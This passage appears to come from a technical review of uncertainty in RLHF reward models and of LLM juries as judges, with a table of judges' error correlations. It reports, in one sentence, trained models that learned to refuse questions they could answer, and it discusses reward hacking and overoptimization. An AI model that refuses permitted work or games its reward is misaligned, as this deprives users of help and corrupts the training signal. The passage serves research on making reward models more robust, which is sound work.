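The width of these distributions mainly reflects disagreement among human raters. Half of the raters may enjoy a joke while the other half find it annoying, and collecting more ratings won't make them agree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that ordinary reward models gave similar scores to answers that raters agreed on and answers that divided them. Models with a variance output could distinguish the two. Collecting several ratings per comparison helps because a model can learn that 70% of raters preferred an answer, instead of only that it won. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four such datasets for training.

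A reward model can also be uncertain because it lacks relevant training data. Raters might all agree about an answer to a legal question, but a reward model that has never been trained on legal questions can't reliably predict their preference. Training it on more legal comparisons would help. Gleave and Irving found that choosing training comparisons with predicted probabilities near 50% did not help their models learn faster. They suspected that this method picked pairs on which people's choices were mostly random.

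When each reward model in an ensemble outputs a mean and a variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the $\sigma^2$ values mostly reflects variation in the raters' judgments, while the variance of the means measures how much the models differ. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) keeps separate terms for the two, but its tests use grid worlds and simulated control tasks rather than language models.

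Disagreement between reward models can also reflect disagreement between people rather than ignorance. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes eight reward models trained so that the share of them preferring an answer matches the share of people who do. Penalizing variance across that ensemble would teach a chatbot to avoid answers that divide people, even if the models had learned people's tastes perfectly.

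Engineers can also use the distributions in training. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) lowers the reward for answers whose predicted reward is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives such adjustments from general principles, one of which is to prepare for the true distribution being worse than predicted. If the predicted distribution is normal and departures from it are penalized in proportion to their KL divergence, this principle gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance, the same form as the rule Coste and colleagues used. But if hurried raters consistently preferred copied sentences, the model would predict their choices well and give copied answers a high mean with a small variance.

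No method of measuring a reward model's uncertainty has yet proved clearly best. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other methods, using language models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and none was consistently best. The choice of method mattered less than the size of the starting model and whether it had already been trained as a reward model. The paper did not test whether any of the methods reduced overoptimization, so a method that did well in its tests could still fail when training pushes a chatbot toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

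### Language models as judges

Developers now often ask a general-purpose language model to judge answers, and some use several models as a jury. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often such judges make the same mistakes. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers from a public benchmark. The fourth column uses the earlier formula for how many independent forecasters a correlated group is worth.

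| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, yet all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Adding the small open models to the six large ones doubled the number of independent judges the group was equivalent to. But the three best judges were more accurate than all eleven, because mistakes lower accuracy even when they are independent. On a second set of questions, about safety, all eleven were more accurate than the three best, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

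Some of the correlation may come from the benchmark. If 4% of its reference answers were wrong and each judge independently erred on another 4% of pairs, the judges would appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for question difficulty barely changed the correlation between the large models, but they measured difficulty by the small models' mistakes, and different questions may be hard for the large models.

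Other studies also found that judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones and that the best judge alone beat the panel. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), juries made up of a single Qwen3 model had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so even an unlimited number of votes would be worth less than 1.1 independent ones. Mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent when the judges received the same instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of judge built to make decisions.

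A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

The trained model then learns the errors that the reward models share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly, because their judge had rated answers of that kind as doubtful. Using a jury of judges with the same bias did not fix this. Tricks that relied on the form of an answer also spread to questions outside the training set, while those that relied on one particular answer did not.

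*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that combining judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. It also warns that dropping answers on which judges disagree could remove cases where a single judge correctly noticed a danger the others missed.

### Evidence from outside the ensemble

Some shared errors are easy to spot without scores. When the share of answers with lists rises from 8% to 50%, a count shows that training has changed how the chatbot answers. The count doesn't prove that the lists are bad, but developers can use it to choose which answers to show to people.

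Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. Their method selected a plain majority vote for all eight sets of questions about factual accuracy that they tested, so the choice of rule may matter less than the labels.

A stronger model is a less reliable standard because it also makes errors. If it underrates an answer by two points, every judge in the ensemble will seem to overrate that answer by two extra points, which looks like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with unrelated errors would solve this problem. In mathematics, an exact solution can serve as one of them. For open-ended questions, they compared two reward models from different families, neither of which was in the ensemble. The rank correlation between the two was −0.21, so they tended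 slightly to rank the answers in opposite orders, and the estimated loss from choosing the wrong answer depended on which one served as the standard.
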